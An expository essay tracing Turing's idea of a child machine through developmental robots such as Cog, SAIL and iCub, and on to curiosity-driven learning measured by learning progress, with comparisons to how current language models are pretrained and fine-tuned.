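# Child machines: can artificial minds be raised rather than trained in bulk?

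## What did Turing propose, and what would test it?

A child machine is a computer program that starts with little knowledge and reaches adult ability through education. The name comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program that converses like an adult, and suggested that programmers instead write something like an infant's mind and have teachers educate it. Researchers have returned to the idea ever since, using robots, video from cameras on babies' heads, and small language models. The builders of today's most capable AI systems mostly instead train a network on a vast amount of existing text, largely in random order, and shape its behaviour afterwards. Experiments can partly answer whether a machine raised in stages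 would have more robust abilities or values, provided "raised" and "robust" are clearly defined.

### The pleasure-pain machine of 1948

In 1947, three years before his proposal, Turing told an audience of London mathematicians, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." He then took a year's leave from the National Physical Laboratory, where he had designed a computer, and in the summer of 1948 he wrote up his ideas in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. The laboratory's director called it a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it.

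In the report, Turing first considered replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, and letting the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but far too slow, and dangerous to passers-by. He settled for a brain with almost no body, which would work on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. This brain would still need schooling. Turing thought it unfair to expect a newly built machine to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people, some of whom were deliberately trying to change how he behaves.

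Turing modelled the infant brain as an "unorganised machine", a large set of simple units wired together at random. In the simplest version, the A-type, each unit holds a 0 or a 1 and takes its two inputs from randomly chosen units. At every tick of a central clock, it outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers now call this a NAND gate, and enough of them together can compute any logical function. The B-type adds a small switch to every connection, so that a teacher can in effect turn connections on and off. Turing asserted that a big enough B-type machine could learn any job. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it, because it cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Putting two switches in a row on each connection fixes this.

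Turing believed that much of the infant's cortex is a machine of this sort. His evidence was that French and English speakers differ in their training, not in how the language parts of their brains developed. But he had no procedure for training a B-type. The machine he did train, the P-type, amounts to a table. Each row represents a situation and lists an act to perform and a digit, 0 or 1, that determines which situation comes next. In an untrained machine, many of the digits are missing. When the machine reaches a row without one, it picks 0 or 1 at random and enters it tentatively. A pain signal from the teacher erases all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

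With N situations, the machine moves from situation s to the remainder of 2s divided by N if the digit is 0, and to the remainder of 2s + 1 divided by N if the digit is 1. In a five-row table similar to one that Copeland and Proudfoot use, the digit in row 2 is already fixed at 0, so the machine moves from situation 2 to situation 4. Row 4 has no digit, so the machine picks one at random. If it picks 0, it moves to situation 3, the remainder of 8 divided by 5. The digit in row 4 is then erased if the teacher signals pain, or made permanent if the teacher signals pleasure, so that situation 4 always leads to situation 3.

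Using pencil and paper, Turing trained a P-type machine with an added external memory until it became a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. He first applied pain continuously and watched the machine's acts for some thousands of steps, until he could tell from outside which situation it was in. This let him reconstruct the table that governed its behaviour. He worked out what the table should contain before he let the machine run freely, punishing each wrong choice and rewarding each right one. Pain and pleasure were therefore a slow way of entering a design he had already completed. Turing found the technique "perhaps a little disappointing", since nobody teaches a child like that.

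Turing had hoped to find out whether a machine that was taught to add, and later to multiply, would reuse its addition routine in multiplication. That would have been direct evidence that early lessons make later ones easier, which is the main argument for raising a machine in stages. But the work was too laborious to do by hand. He wanted to program the teaching policy into a computer, let teacher and pupil run, and check in occasionally as a kind of "inspector of schools".

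In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, Rouly describes software and hardware versions of Turing's P-type machine built half a century later. In one trial, 255 simulated mice with P-type controllers had to follow a smell to whichever feeding station was active. Most failed to learn how to survive. Three learned it so well that Rouly had to switch them off, and their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not explore. A few successes in 255 are weak evidence that pleasure and pain work as a general method of teaching, and the successful mice had learned only a very narrow skill.

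### The child machine of 1950

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" estimates the labor needed to program a machine to play the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a good player would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need about fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

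Turing attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. A programmer could supply the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. Psychologists have since disputed how blank the sheets are. Turing wrote that one could also build in a complete system of logical inference, and that opinions might differ on how much complexity suits a child machine. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

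Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and teach the next. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

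The child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but Turing did not think this mattered much. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and still received an education. He thought teaching requires some way for teacher and pupil to communicate with each other.

Turing argued that rewards and punishments alone convey very little information. If the teacher can only signal "good" or "bad", the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to recite, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. A teacher who gave one signal every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to deliver a billion binary digits, Turing's own storage estimate.

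Turing's remedy was to have the teacher use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language. From then on, the teacher would teach mostly by giving orders, through channels Turing called "unemotional". He sketched how this might work in a machine with built-in logic. The machine holds as established facts that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher has just said "Do your homework now". It combines the two, the order itself becomes an established fact, and the machine is built to start the homework when that happens. Turing's account of the machine's education covers skills and obedience but not kindness or honesty.

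Turing acknowledged that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, even when he can partly predict what it will do. He expected this to hold most strongly in the later stages of education. Teaching a machine means giving up the clear picture of its state at each moment that a programmer normally tries to keep, and this drawback matters more now than it did in Turing's time.

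Turing reported that he had experimented with one child machine and taught it "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify it as the P-type machine of 1948, though Copeland, introducing Turing's essay in a later edition, says only that this is probable. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing admitted that his teaching had needed "a very great deal" of intervention. He also suggested in that broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, that a child machine might even develop emotions "as a sort of by-product of genuine teaching".

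In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) held that education would in practice be essential to producing an intelligent machine in a reasonable time, and he based this on an analogy with humans. He had already conceded in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He also left open whether to start with something abstract like chess or to buy the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both.

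### How developers make a language model today

The neural networks behind current AI resemble Turing's unorganised machines, but their connections carry adjustable numbers, called weights, where the B-type machine had switches. Copeland and Proudfoot single out weights as the thing Turing missed. Weights made training practical because, unlike switches, they can change by a tiny amount at each step, which lets training gradually approach a good setting.

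A language model is a large network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining is the first and longest phase of making it. The model processes existing text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position it gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes the loss, −log p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The text already contains the correct answers, so no teacher has to mark the predictions. Developers mostly shuffle the documents so that each small batch resembles the whole and the weights don't shift sharply towards the most recent subject.

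A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training covers the later phases of training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with examples, feedback or rewards. They usually begin with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case conversations with good answers. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and their aims may be quite different from the developer's.

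Reinforcement learning usually follows. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that acts which led to high rewards become more likely. Formally, it tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the act is writing an answer, and the reward may come from a program that checks a calculation or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Turing's 1950 description of his reward and punishment signals nearly defines reinforcement learning, though Rouly calls the P-type's likeness to the modern method only qualitative.

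Bulk training is training on a very large, mostly shuffled body of existing data that the model did not gather or choose. Pretraining fits this definition exactly, since the documents were written for other readers and each one arrives whether or not the model has learned from the last. Reinforcement learning fits it poorly, because the model learns from responses to its own attempts. A current language model is therefore trained in bulk and then coached. Turing would have used rewards to get language started and then taught through language, whereas developers let the model learn language from text first and add rewards later. His argument about information suggests that this reversed order works because rewards carry too little information to build a mind but enough to steer one that can already read and write.

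### Five parts of a childhood

A human childhood differs from pretraining in many ways, so an experiment that changed all of them together could not show which one mattered. Experiments can vary five of these differences separately.

A learner's starting structure is everything it has before its first lesson, including the layout of its network and any built-in knowledge, such as that objects persist when out of sight. Researchers could test the effect of starting structure by giving identical lessons to two learners that differ only in what their designers built in.

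A child also sees the world from a single moving viewpoint, and much of what it sees results from what it just did. Turing's remarks on Helen Keller suggest that he thought eyes and limbs were unnecessary, but his proposal to give a machine sense organs gives perception a larger role. The natural test is to train one network on video from a child's head camera and an identical network on the same number of hours of video from ordinary sources, then compare them.

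Children also choose what to practise. Turing's plan of education leaves little room for this, since the teacher sets the exercises, although his 1948 report does say that a mind needs "initiative" as well as discipline. To test the effect of choice, an experimenter can let one learner pick its exercises and give another a random draw from the same pool. For a sharper test, the experimenter can also give the first learner's choices to a third learner with different starting weights. This helps to separate the skill of picking exercises that are good in general from the skill of picking ones that suit the learner at the time.

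The order of lessons is the easiest ingredient to isolate. Researchers can train one learner on examples arranged from easy to hard, train another on the same examples shuffled, and compare the results. It is harder to isolate the effect of a responsive teacher, whose next sentence depends on the pupil's last. The cleanest control is to record the lessons and replay them to a second learner as fixed text, so that both learners get the same words but only the first gets replies to what it says.

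The five comparisons mean little unless both sides have the same amount of data and computing power. Even then, a negative result for one ingredient does not show that the ingredients would fail together. For instance, order may matter only for a learner whose actions determine what it encounters next, and a test of order on a fixed set of texts would miss that effect.

### What "sturdier" means

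For abilities it means two things. One is data efficiency, which is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of data. If n(s) is the number of examples a learner needs to reach score s on some test, the learner with the smaller n(s) is more efficient at that score. The ranking can change with the score because the two learners' curves can cross. A learner that is raised might be far ahead of one trained in bulk after the first million words, but behind it after the first billion.

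The other is success in new situations, such as when a robot that can grasp the cups it practised on has to grasp a bottle. A common measure is the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar tests, but a learner that does badly on both shows hardly any drop. A better method is to compare learners that score equally on familiar tests and see which scores higher on unfamiliar ones.

Values have to be measured differently. Here, a machine has a value such as honesty if it reliably acts that way across many situations, whatever goes on inside it. The value is robust under pressure if it survives clever arguments, role-play, insistent users and tasks where a lie would earn a higher score. It is robust under further training if it survives later changes to the weights, whether from harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task or from a deliberate attempt to remove it. A single test of good behaviour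 at the end of training measures neither kind of robustness. To measure the second, an experimenter can count how many steps of training against honesty it takes to halve the rate of honest answers.

There is no reason to expect perfect scores. Turing wrote that learned processes never give complete certainty of result; "if they did they could not be unlearnt." Sturdiness is also not always desirable, since a machine that picked up a bad value early and kept it through every later correction would do very well on these tests.

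## How far did robots raised like infants get?

Robots raised like infants have learned to look, reach, grasp, push objects around and name a few of them. None has developed into anything like a three-year-old, and researchers still disagree about why. The attempts began barely a year after Turing's paper came out, when a student who had read it tried its idea on a computer.

### Oettinger's two programs

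In October 1951 Anthony Oettinger, who was spending a year at Cambridge between two Harvard degrees, read "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" because his supervisor, Maurice Wilkes, suggested it. Oettinger thought it "funny as hell in parts". Wilkes's laboratory ran the EDSAC, the second electronic computer to store its own programs, and Oettinger stayed up nights writing programs for it that could learn.

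Oettinger's "shopping programme" imitates a small child on an errand in a world of eight shops. When asked for something it has never come across, the program visits shops at random until it finds the item, and records a few other things that each shop stocks. The next time someone asks for one of those things, it goes straight to the right shop. Proudfoot (2017) points out in *Child machines* that Oettinger called the program a child machine. Oettinger also argued that it would pass a version of Turing's imitation game in which the only question allowed is which shop sells a given article. But he knew that he had fixed in advance everything the program could ever learn.

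So he wrote a second program with no built-in task. Mendon-Plasek describes it in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*. The program receives a number and answers with another, and a teacher then types in a third to signal approval or disapproval. Repeated approval turns a response into a habit. Random fluctuations sometimes produce a different response, which gives the teacher something new to approve. Habits also fade slowly.

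Oettinger hoped that many such units, feeding their outputs to one another, would manage something as complex as shopping, but they never did. By May 1952 he was describing his paper as "somewhat pessimistic", and the program still only connected numbers with numbers. It was more general than the program with a built-in task, which was competent but narrow, yet it could do almost nothing. Every later project in this line had to find a middle ground between these two designs.

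### The founding claims of developmental robotics

Few people took up the idea in the next three decades. It returned in the late 1980s and the 1990s, this time with a theory. Developmental robotics, the field that builds robots meant to acquire skills in stages through their own experience, rests on three claims.

One idea behind these robots is that a body shapes what its owner can learn. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in 1991 that engineers who write concepts into a machine nearly always write the wrong ones, because the machine's senses differ from theirs and people are poor judges of which concepts they use. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011), a survey of the field, gives containment as an example. A programmer can label one thing as inside another. A robot that has spent time stuffing objects into boxes could also learn about things that are too big to fit, half in, or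 leaking out, and people rely on these details when they use containers as a metaphor.

Another claim is that skills build on earlier skills. Here the field borrowed from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described infant development in terms of units of knowledge he called schemas. A schema joins a situation, an action and an expected result, as when a baby pulls a string and expects the rattle on the end to shake. In Piaget's account, a new schema lets the infant notice things it could not notice before and changes how it uses older skills.

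The last claim is that the designer should not know the tasks in advance. Juyang Weng of Michigan State University and six colleagues based "autonomous mental development" on this idea in *Science* in 2001. Engineers usually study a task, choose a way to represent it and write a program for it. Weng's group proposed that they instead build a body, write a general learning program, switch the robot on and leave the tasks to whoever teaches it afterwards. *Autonomous Mental Development*, an overview from the IEEE, the professional body that launched a journal for the field in 2009, adds that the robot's repertoire should grow through intrinsic motivation (rewards that the learner computes for itself) and feedback from its surroundings. The designer is kept from knowing the tasks partly because hand-coded knowledge is hard to maintain. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning,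 stated the principle that an AI system can maintain only the knowledge it can check for itself. A robot cannot revise a hand-coded fact when circumstances change, because it has no record of what the fact was based on.

### Cog

Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein started the Cog project at MIT in 1993. Cog was an adult-sized torso with a head, arms, cameras and microphones but no legs. It was controlled by a set of computers that stood next to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who advised the project, said the robot would have an artificial infancy despite its size.

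Cog's builders gave it reflexes, such as turning its eyes towards movement, along with springy joints and a routine for finding faces. It then learned to point by repeatedly looking at a spot, swinging its arm, seeing where its hand had ended up and adjusting the mapping from eye position to arm position. Many helpers also trained it to reach for objects and play with toys. Proudfoot observes that this often left the engineers largely ignorant of what was going on inside the robot, as Turing had predicted the teacher of such a machine would be.

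The best experiment on Cog came near the end, in 2003. It is hard to tell from a camera image where a toy stops and the table starts if neither is moving. Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog sweep its arm across the table and compare the images from just before and just after contact. Whatever had started moving, apart from the arm, was the object. After enough poking, Cog also learned that a toy car rolls along its length while a bottle rolls sideways, and it could choose a push that would set either one rolling. This is decent evidence for the claim about bodies, because the robot got the information by acting. But it doesn't show that a body is necessary, since networks trained in bulk on photographs with the objects outlined can now find the edges of toys without touching them.

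MIT retired Cog around that time. Students had built most of its abilities as separate projects, each with its own learning method, and nobody had combined them into a single process of development like a child's.

### SAIL

Weng's robot SAIL, built around the end of the 1990s, went further towards a blank slate. It had wheels, an arm, two camera eyes, microphones and touch sensors. A teacher could push it along, press a "good" or "bad" button, or talk to it. Its designers built in only the senses and one general method for storing and retrieving experience, with no knowledge of corridors, objects or words.

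The method treats each camera image as a long list of numbers and stores it with the action that accompanied it. The stored experiences form a tree. At each branching, the program looks for the features that best separate experiences that require different actions, and ignores the rest. When a new image comes in, the program follows the branches to the most similar stored experience and repeats its action. This search had to be fast because SAIL had to learn while it was moving, and the tree keeps it fast. If every branching splits the stored experiences in half, finding one among a million takes about 20 steps.

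Teachers pushed SAIL through the corridors of a university building until it could steer through them by itself. They taught it to respond to spoken commands in much the same way, by speaking while they guided its movements. Yilu Zhang and Weng later taught it a new command that stood for a sequence of commands it already knew, a small example of one lesson building on earlier ones.

SAIL comes closest of the three to what Weng asked for, since the same program learned to drive and to obey. But everything it did amounted to retrieving the right response to a situation that resembled an earlier one, and a teacher had chosen the chain it learned. SAIL had richer input than Oettinger's second program, but it still needed somebody to choose every next step.

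### iCub

The European Commission began funding the iCub project, based in Genoa, in 2004. Metta, who had worked on the poking experiment, became one of its leaders. The robot is about the size of a small child, a little over a metre tall, and has 53 motorised joints, many of them in the hands. Its makers published the designs so that laboratories could work on the same body instead of each building its own. Several dozen copies exist.

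An iCub comes with software for controlling its joints, and most experiments add more. In 2010, for instance, a team including Metta taught one to shoot a toy bow. The learning algorithm took fewer than ten shots to work out how to aim, while conventional controllers moved the arms. The engineering was impressive, but it had very little to do with how a child develops.

Two other experiments are closer to the field's claims. In one, published in 2014, James Law and colleagues took an iCub through continuous development from random eye and limb movements to coordinated reaching and simple handling of objects. They restricted the movement of some joints at first, released them in an order based on research on infants, and found that what the robot had learned at one stage helped it at the next. Turing had wanted to look for this effect with addition and multiplication.

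Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and colleagues (2015) used an iCub robot to study how words are learned. The robot repeatedly saw one object on its left and another on its right. The experimenters then removed both and said a new word while the robot looked at the empty place on the left. When asked for the object with that name, the robot picked the one that had been on the left, because its posture had linked the word to the object. If its posture changed between seeing the object and hearing the word, the link failed. The robot's body had clearly shaped what it learned. These results gave the team a prediction to test on infants, who behaved the same way.

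Nobody has shown one iCub going through all of this in sequence, with reaching leading to handling, handling to words, and words to being taught. Experiments have tended to start the robot from scratch.

### McCarthy: babies don't start from nothing

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that attempts to raise robots like infants started with too little built in. McCarthy (1997) argued in *The Well-Designed Child* that what a child learns about the world depends on the mental structure it is born with. In slides for a talk with the same title, McCarthy (2007) argued against starting from a blank slate. The world consists of lasting solid objects, but the senses deliver surfaces that change whenever the head moves. He bet that inferring the objects from the surfaces would take very long, and he didn't think any AI system had done it. Since evolution has already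 given children this knowledge, he thought a robot should start with it too. His list of what to build in includes three-dimensional objects that persist out of sight, continuous motion, the difference between appearance and reality, and kinds such as lemons, whose members share properties the child has yet to discover.

McCarthy's main example was an experiment that Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, repeated in 1993 with babies who, in McCarthy's account, were two months old. A baby watches one object go behind a screen, and soon a second object comes out on the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. This repeats until the baby gets bored. Then the screen is removed. In one version the first object hits the second, and in the other it stops short but the second object starts moving anyway. Babies who had watched the first phase looked longer at the version without contact,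 as if it surprised them, while babies who had not seen that phase looked equally long at both. McCarthy challenged roboticists to build a robot baby that does this "honestly", meaning that it may start with knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects, but not with the two already combined.

Even a two-month-old has had several hundred waking hours to watch things, so the result can't fully separate inborn knowledge from quick learning. McCarthy's argument explains SAIL's stall best. It explains the other two less well, because both had a fair amount built in and still stalled. He could answer that reflexes and joint controllers are the wrong things to build in, and that none of these robots started with the idea that objects persist.

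Gary Drescher's simulated infant of 1991, which predates all three robots, is a partial counterexample because it got some way towards the concept of an object without starting with it. It had a hand, an eye and a mouth in a world of seven squares by seven. It began with bare actions and learned schemas, such as that moving its hand backwards from in front of its mouth makes hand and mouth touch. Grabbing worked only sometimes, because objects occasionally moved, so the program created an internal marker that stayed on while recent grabs had succeeded. Guerin reads this marker as an approximation of the concept of an object. However, the program was too inefficient to have worked in a larger world.

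### Minsky: the learner runs out of ways to think

Marvin Minsky (2005) wrote in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, that several projects had tried to build a baby machine and that each "made progress at first but eventually stopped extending itself". He suspected that the programs had failed to find good new ways to represent knowledge.

Minsky argued that this should be hard because a new method usually works worse than the old one until the learner has practised it, as when someone switches from two-finger typing to touch typing. A machine that keeps whatever works best today will therefore never practise a new method long enough to benefit from it. And the better a system already works, the more likely any given change is to make it worse. A machine that learns too freely fills up with irrelevant rules, so it needs a way to work out which of its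 actions contributed to a success. Minsky dismissed only baby machines that start from scratch, since he thought human babies are born with machinery for constructing new ways to think. Three years later, he wrote on a slide in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* that baby machines "never developed high cognitive levels".

Guerin looked for a system that showed Piaget's kind of stage transition, in which a new skill lets the learner notice something new and old skills change as a result. He found none that showed it convincingly. The robot dog in the Playground Experiment, a test of curiosity, moved on to new activities by itself, but only because it had stopped learning from the old ones. An earlier review by Christopher Prince and colleagues had also found systems that developed from one stage to the next and then stopped.

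Minsky's diagnosis is less well supported. Harold Chaput's 2004 robot had to find balls and pick them up, using a camera that reported only which of five sectors contained something. The robot developed a new and useful representation, in the form of internal markers for when a ball was slightly off centre within its sector, which it could not sense directly. It also learned to make a double turn at the start instead of correcting its course halfway. It got no further, but its world held only identical balls on a flat floor, and it is hard to say what else there was to learn.

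His argument also ruled out an approach that later worked. In the same chapter he predicted that very large neural networks would never become especially clever, because they represent everything with numbers. He also doubted that a machine could get common sense from the web, since people don't write down what everyone knows. His example was a girl who wants to buy a kite as a present, shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing. Any current language model can explain that she has no money. These models are very large neural networks, and they learned from vastly more data than any robot infant has had.

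### Short lives and small worlds

That suggests the robots fell short because they had so little experience, which is a duller explanation but one more favourable to the roboticists. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 3,600 hours of experience by its first birthday. A typical experiment with these robots ran for hours, or at most days, because motors overheat, cables in the fingers snap, and someone has to be in the room. Computing power was also scarce. SAIL had to see, remember and act in real time on an on-board PC with about half a gigabyte of memory. On this account, nobody has refuted the idea of a child machine, because nobody has run one for long enough to test it.

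Fragile hardware can't fully explain why the robots levelled off, because most of the systems in Guerin's survey ran in simulation, where an infant never breaks and can run for as long as its makers want, and they levelled off too. But Guerin also found that nearly all of these simulated worlds were too simple to contain much common sense. Brooks had warned in 1991 that researchers who simplify the world tend to leave out the hard part of the problem and then believe they have solved it. The physical robots had a rich world but short lives. Up to the time of Guerin's survey, hardly anyone had tried giving a machine both a rich world and a long life, as a child has. Without such experiments, the evidence isn't enough to decide between McCarthy, Minsky and the roboticists.

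### Measured against a toddler

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, concluded that the abilities of developmental systems "do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". They advocate the approach, so they had no reason to understate its results. By their account, such systems could perceive with several senses, recognise objects and handle them. Working models of planning, curiosity and language learning existed, but researchers had yet to adapt them to robots that learn through a body. The systems also lacked the later abilities of gesture, speech, reading and writing. These gaps are serious because a child learns most of what it will ever know from other people.

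Their example of an ability beyond the gap is a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of presents, gets up from his blocks and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to recognise that the father wants to put the presents in the closet, that he can't free a hand to open the door without dropping them, and that it could open the door for him.

Robots can seem to develop more like infants than they do. Diego-san, a robot toddler with a realistic face, learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth much as infants do. It also smiled with the timing of a four-month-old, but researchers had programmed that timing from measurements of real infants. People responded to the robot as mothers do to babies. In 2017, Proudfoot judged that the field was still far from building a machine with the social intelligence of an infant, let alone a toddler.

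### A robot that starts with a pretrained model

Ciria and Lara (2026), in *Cognitive Robotics Review*, found that most projects still study one mechanism at a time and seldom combine them. There has been some progress on the simulated infants themselves. A simulated baby called Baby Sophia began touching its own body and watching its own hands as it explored, without being given any goal. Another simulator, MIMo v2, lets the infant's body grow between birth and early childhood, so its limbs, senses and reaction times change while it learns.

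Outside the field, robots have improved through bulk training. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Octo and OpenVLA, both from 2024, each learned from about 800,000 to 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, and OpenVLA also started from a pretrained language model. Such a model can work across different robots and follow instructions for many tasks, which none of the infant robots came close to doing.

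Ciria and Lara propose using these pretrained models to give a robot what evolution gives a baby. The robot would start with Octo's ability to see and move. A second system, driven by intrinsic motivation, would track the robot's prediction errors and pick goals that match its current ability. This in effect accepts McCarthy's point about the starting structure, but nobody would have to design that structure by hand. As they acknowledge, the proposal is in tension with the field's own principles, because the robot would begin with abstractions it hadn't learned from its own experience.

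One part of the idea, learning from one's own experience, already works. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence let a pretrained vision-language-action model practise on real robots, with rewards and human corrections, at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, the practice more than doubled how much the robots got done per hour. However, the engineers chose the tasks, so this did not test the claim about the ignorant designer. To test that claim, someone would have to compare two copies of one pretrained robot, one choosing its own practice and the other practising at random.

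## Can curiosity tell a machine what to practise?

A robot that picks its own practice needs a way to rank the options without anyone marking its attempts. Babies seem to have one. A baby will often ignore the toy an adult holds out and reach for the adult's keys instead. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner take such play as a sign that infants have some internal source of reward. The artificial version is called intrinsic motivation. If the robot also has an outside task, designers usually add the two rewards to get e + βi, where e is the task reward, i is the learner's intrinsic reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts.

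Choosing i is the hard part. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that people find partly familiar, partly new things the most rewarding. That sounds right, but a programmer has to express it as a number.

### Why surprise is a bad guide

The obvious way to make a robot curious is to reward it for surprise. The robot predicts what its senses will register after each action, and it is rewarded more for larger errors. A large error suggests that there is something left to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a reward of this kind in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), programs trained on such a reward alone, without the game score, learned to play many Atari video games.

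But errors also come from things nobody can learn. Suppose one button flips a fair coin and shows a 0 or a 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every press. Another activity starts with an error of 0.6, and practice would bring it down to 0.01. A learner that seeks surprise will practise the second activity until its error drops below 0.25, then switch to the coin and stay there.

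Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a curious machine that keeps watching a screen of static. In the 2018 experiments, adding such a TV to a simulated maze slowed learning drastically. Some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

The noise doesn't have to be truly random. Oudeyer and his co-authors describe a robot that discovers it bounces unpredictably when it runs fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it, so it could keep ramming the wall until it broke itself.

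One attempted fix is to make the learner predict only what its own actions can affect, so that it ignores static on a distant screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how experimenters defeated this fix by giving the agent a remote control, which made the static a result of its own actions.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own solution, also from 1991, was to reward the learner for reducing its prediction error. This reward, called learning progress, is the rate at which the learner's errors in an activity are falling. Static never becomes more predictable, so it produces no reward.

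The words "in some activity" matter. Early versions compared a robot's latest errors with its previous ones, whatever it had been doing. A robot that gave up a hard task, with an error of 0.9, for one it had mastered, with an error of 0.02, would collect a reward of 0.88 for having learned nothing. It would do best by switching back and forth. The 2007 design therefore keeps a separate list of errors for each kind of activity. For an activity k, learning progress is

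LP(k) = E₁(k) − E₂(k)

where E₁ is the mean prediction error in an earlier window of attempts at k and E₂ is the mean error in the latest window. Here is an invented example with four attempts in each window.

| Activity | Earlier errors | E₁ | Latest errors | E₂ | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a wall (mastered) | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball (learnable) | 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
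| Watching static (noise) | 1.02, 0.85, 0.97, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90, 1.01, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

A learner that seeks surprise would choose the static, where its latest error is largest, while one that seeks progress would push the ball. Once the second learner can predict the ball, E₁ and E₂ will both be close to zero, so the reward will be too, and the learner will move on to something else.

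The 0.01 for static arose by chance, and a larger chance difference could mislead the learner. If single errors have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the means of two separate windows of n errors has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). Averaging 25 errors instead of 4 makes false progress 2.5 times smaller, but the learner then takes longer to notice real progress. Oudeyer and colleagues typically compared an average of about 25 errors with the same average 15 attempts earlier, so their windows overlapped.

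They first tried the rule on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. It had to predict its distance from a toy after each action. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. The robot started with no information about these ranges. It concentrated first on the easy sounds, then on those that made the toy stand still, and mostly left the random ones alone.

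The team also tested otherwise identical robots that chose actions either at random or for the largest expected error. The random robot was ahead at first, because the curious one was practising the easy sounds, but the curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned the part worth learning about 2.6 times faster than the random one. This is a clean test of how the choice of actions affects learning, but the team had built a world in which a third of all sounds led to pure noise, and random practice wastes less time when there is less noise.

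### The Playground Experiment

For their main experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Five numbers described an action: two for the angle of the head, two for the strength and angle of the swing, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It started with no knowledge of how its actions affected its sensors.

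The program worked out for itself which of the dog's actions belonged together. All the dog's experiences started in one region, and when a region held too many, the program split it in two. It might separate deep crouches from shallow ones, for example. It chose the split that made the outcomes on each side as similar to one another as possible. Each region had its own list of errors and its own predictor, which looked up similar past experiences. To choose an action, the program generated a set of candidates, found each one's region, and took the candidate whose region had recently shown the most progress. About a third of the time it acted at random, which let it discover when a neglected region had become interesting.

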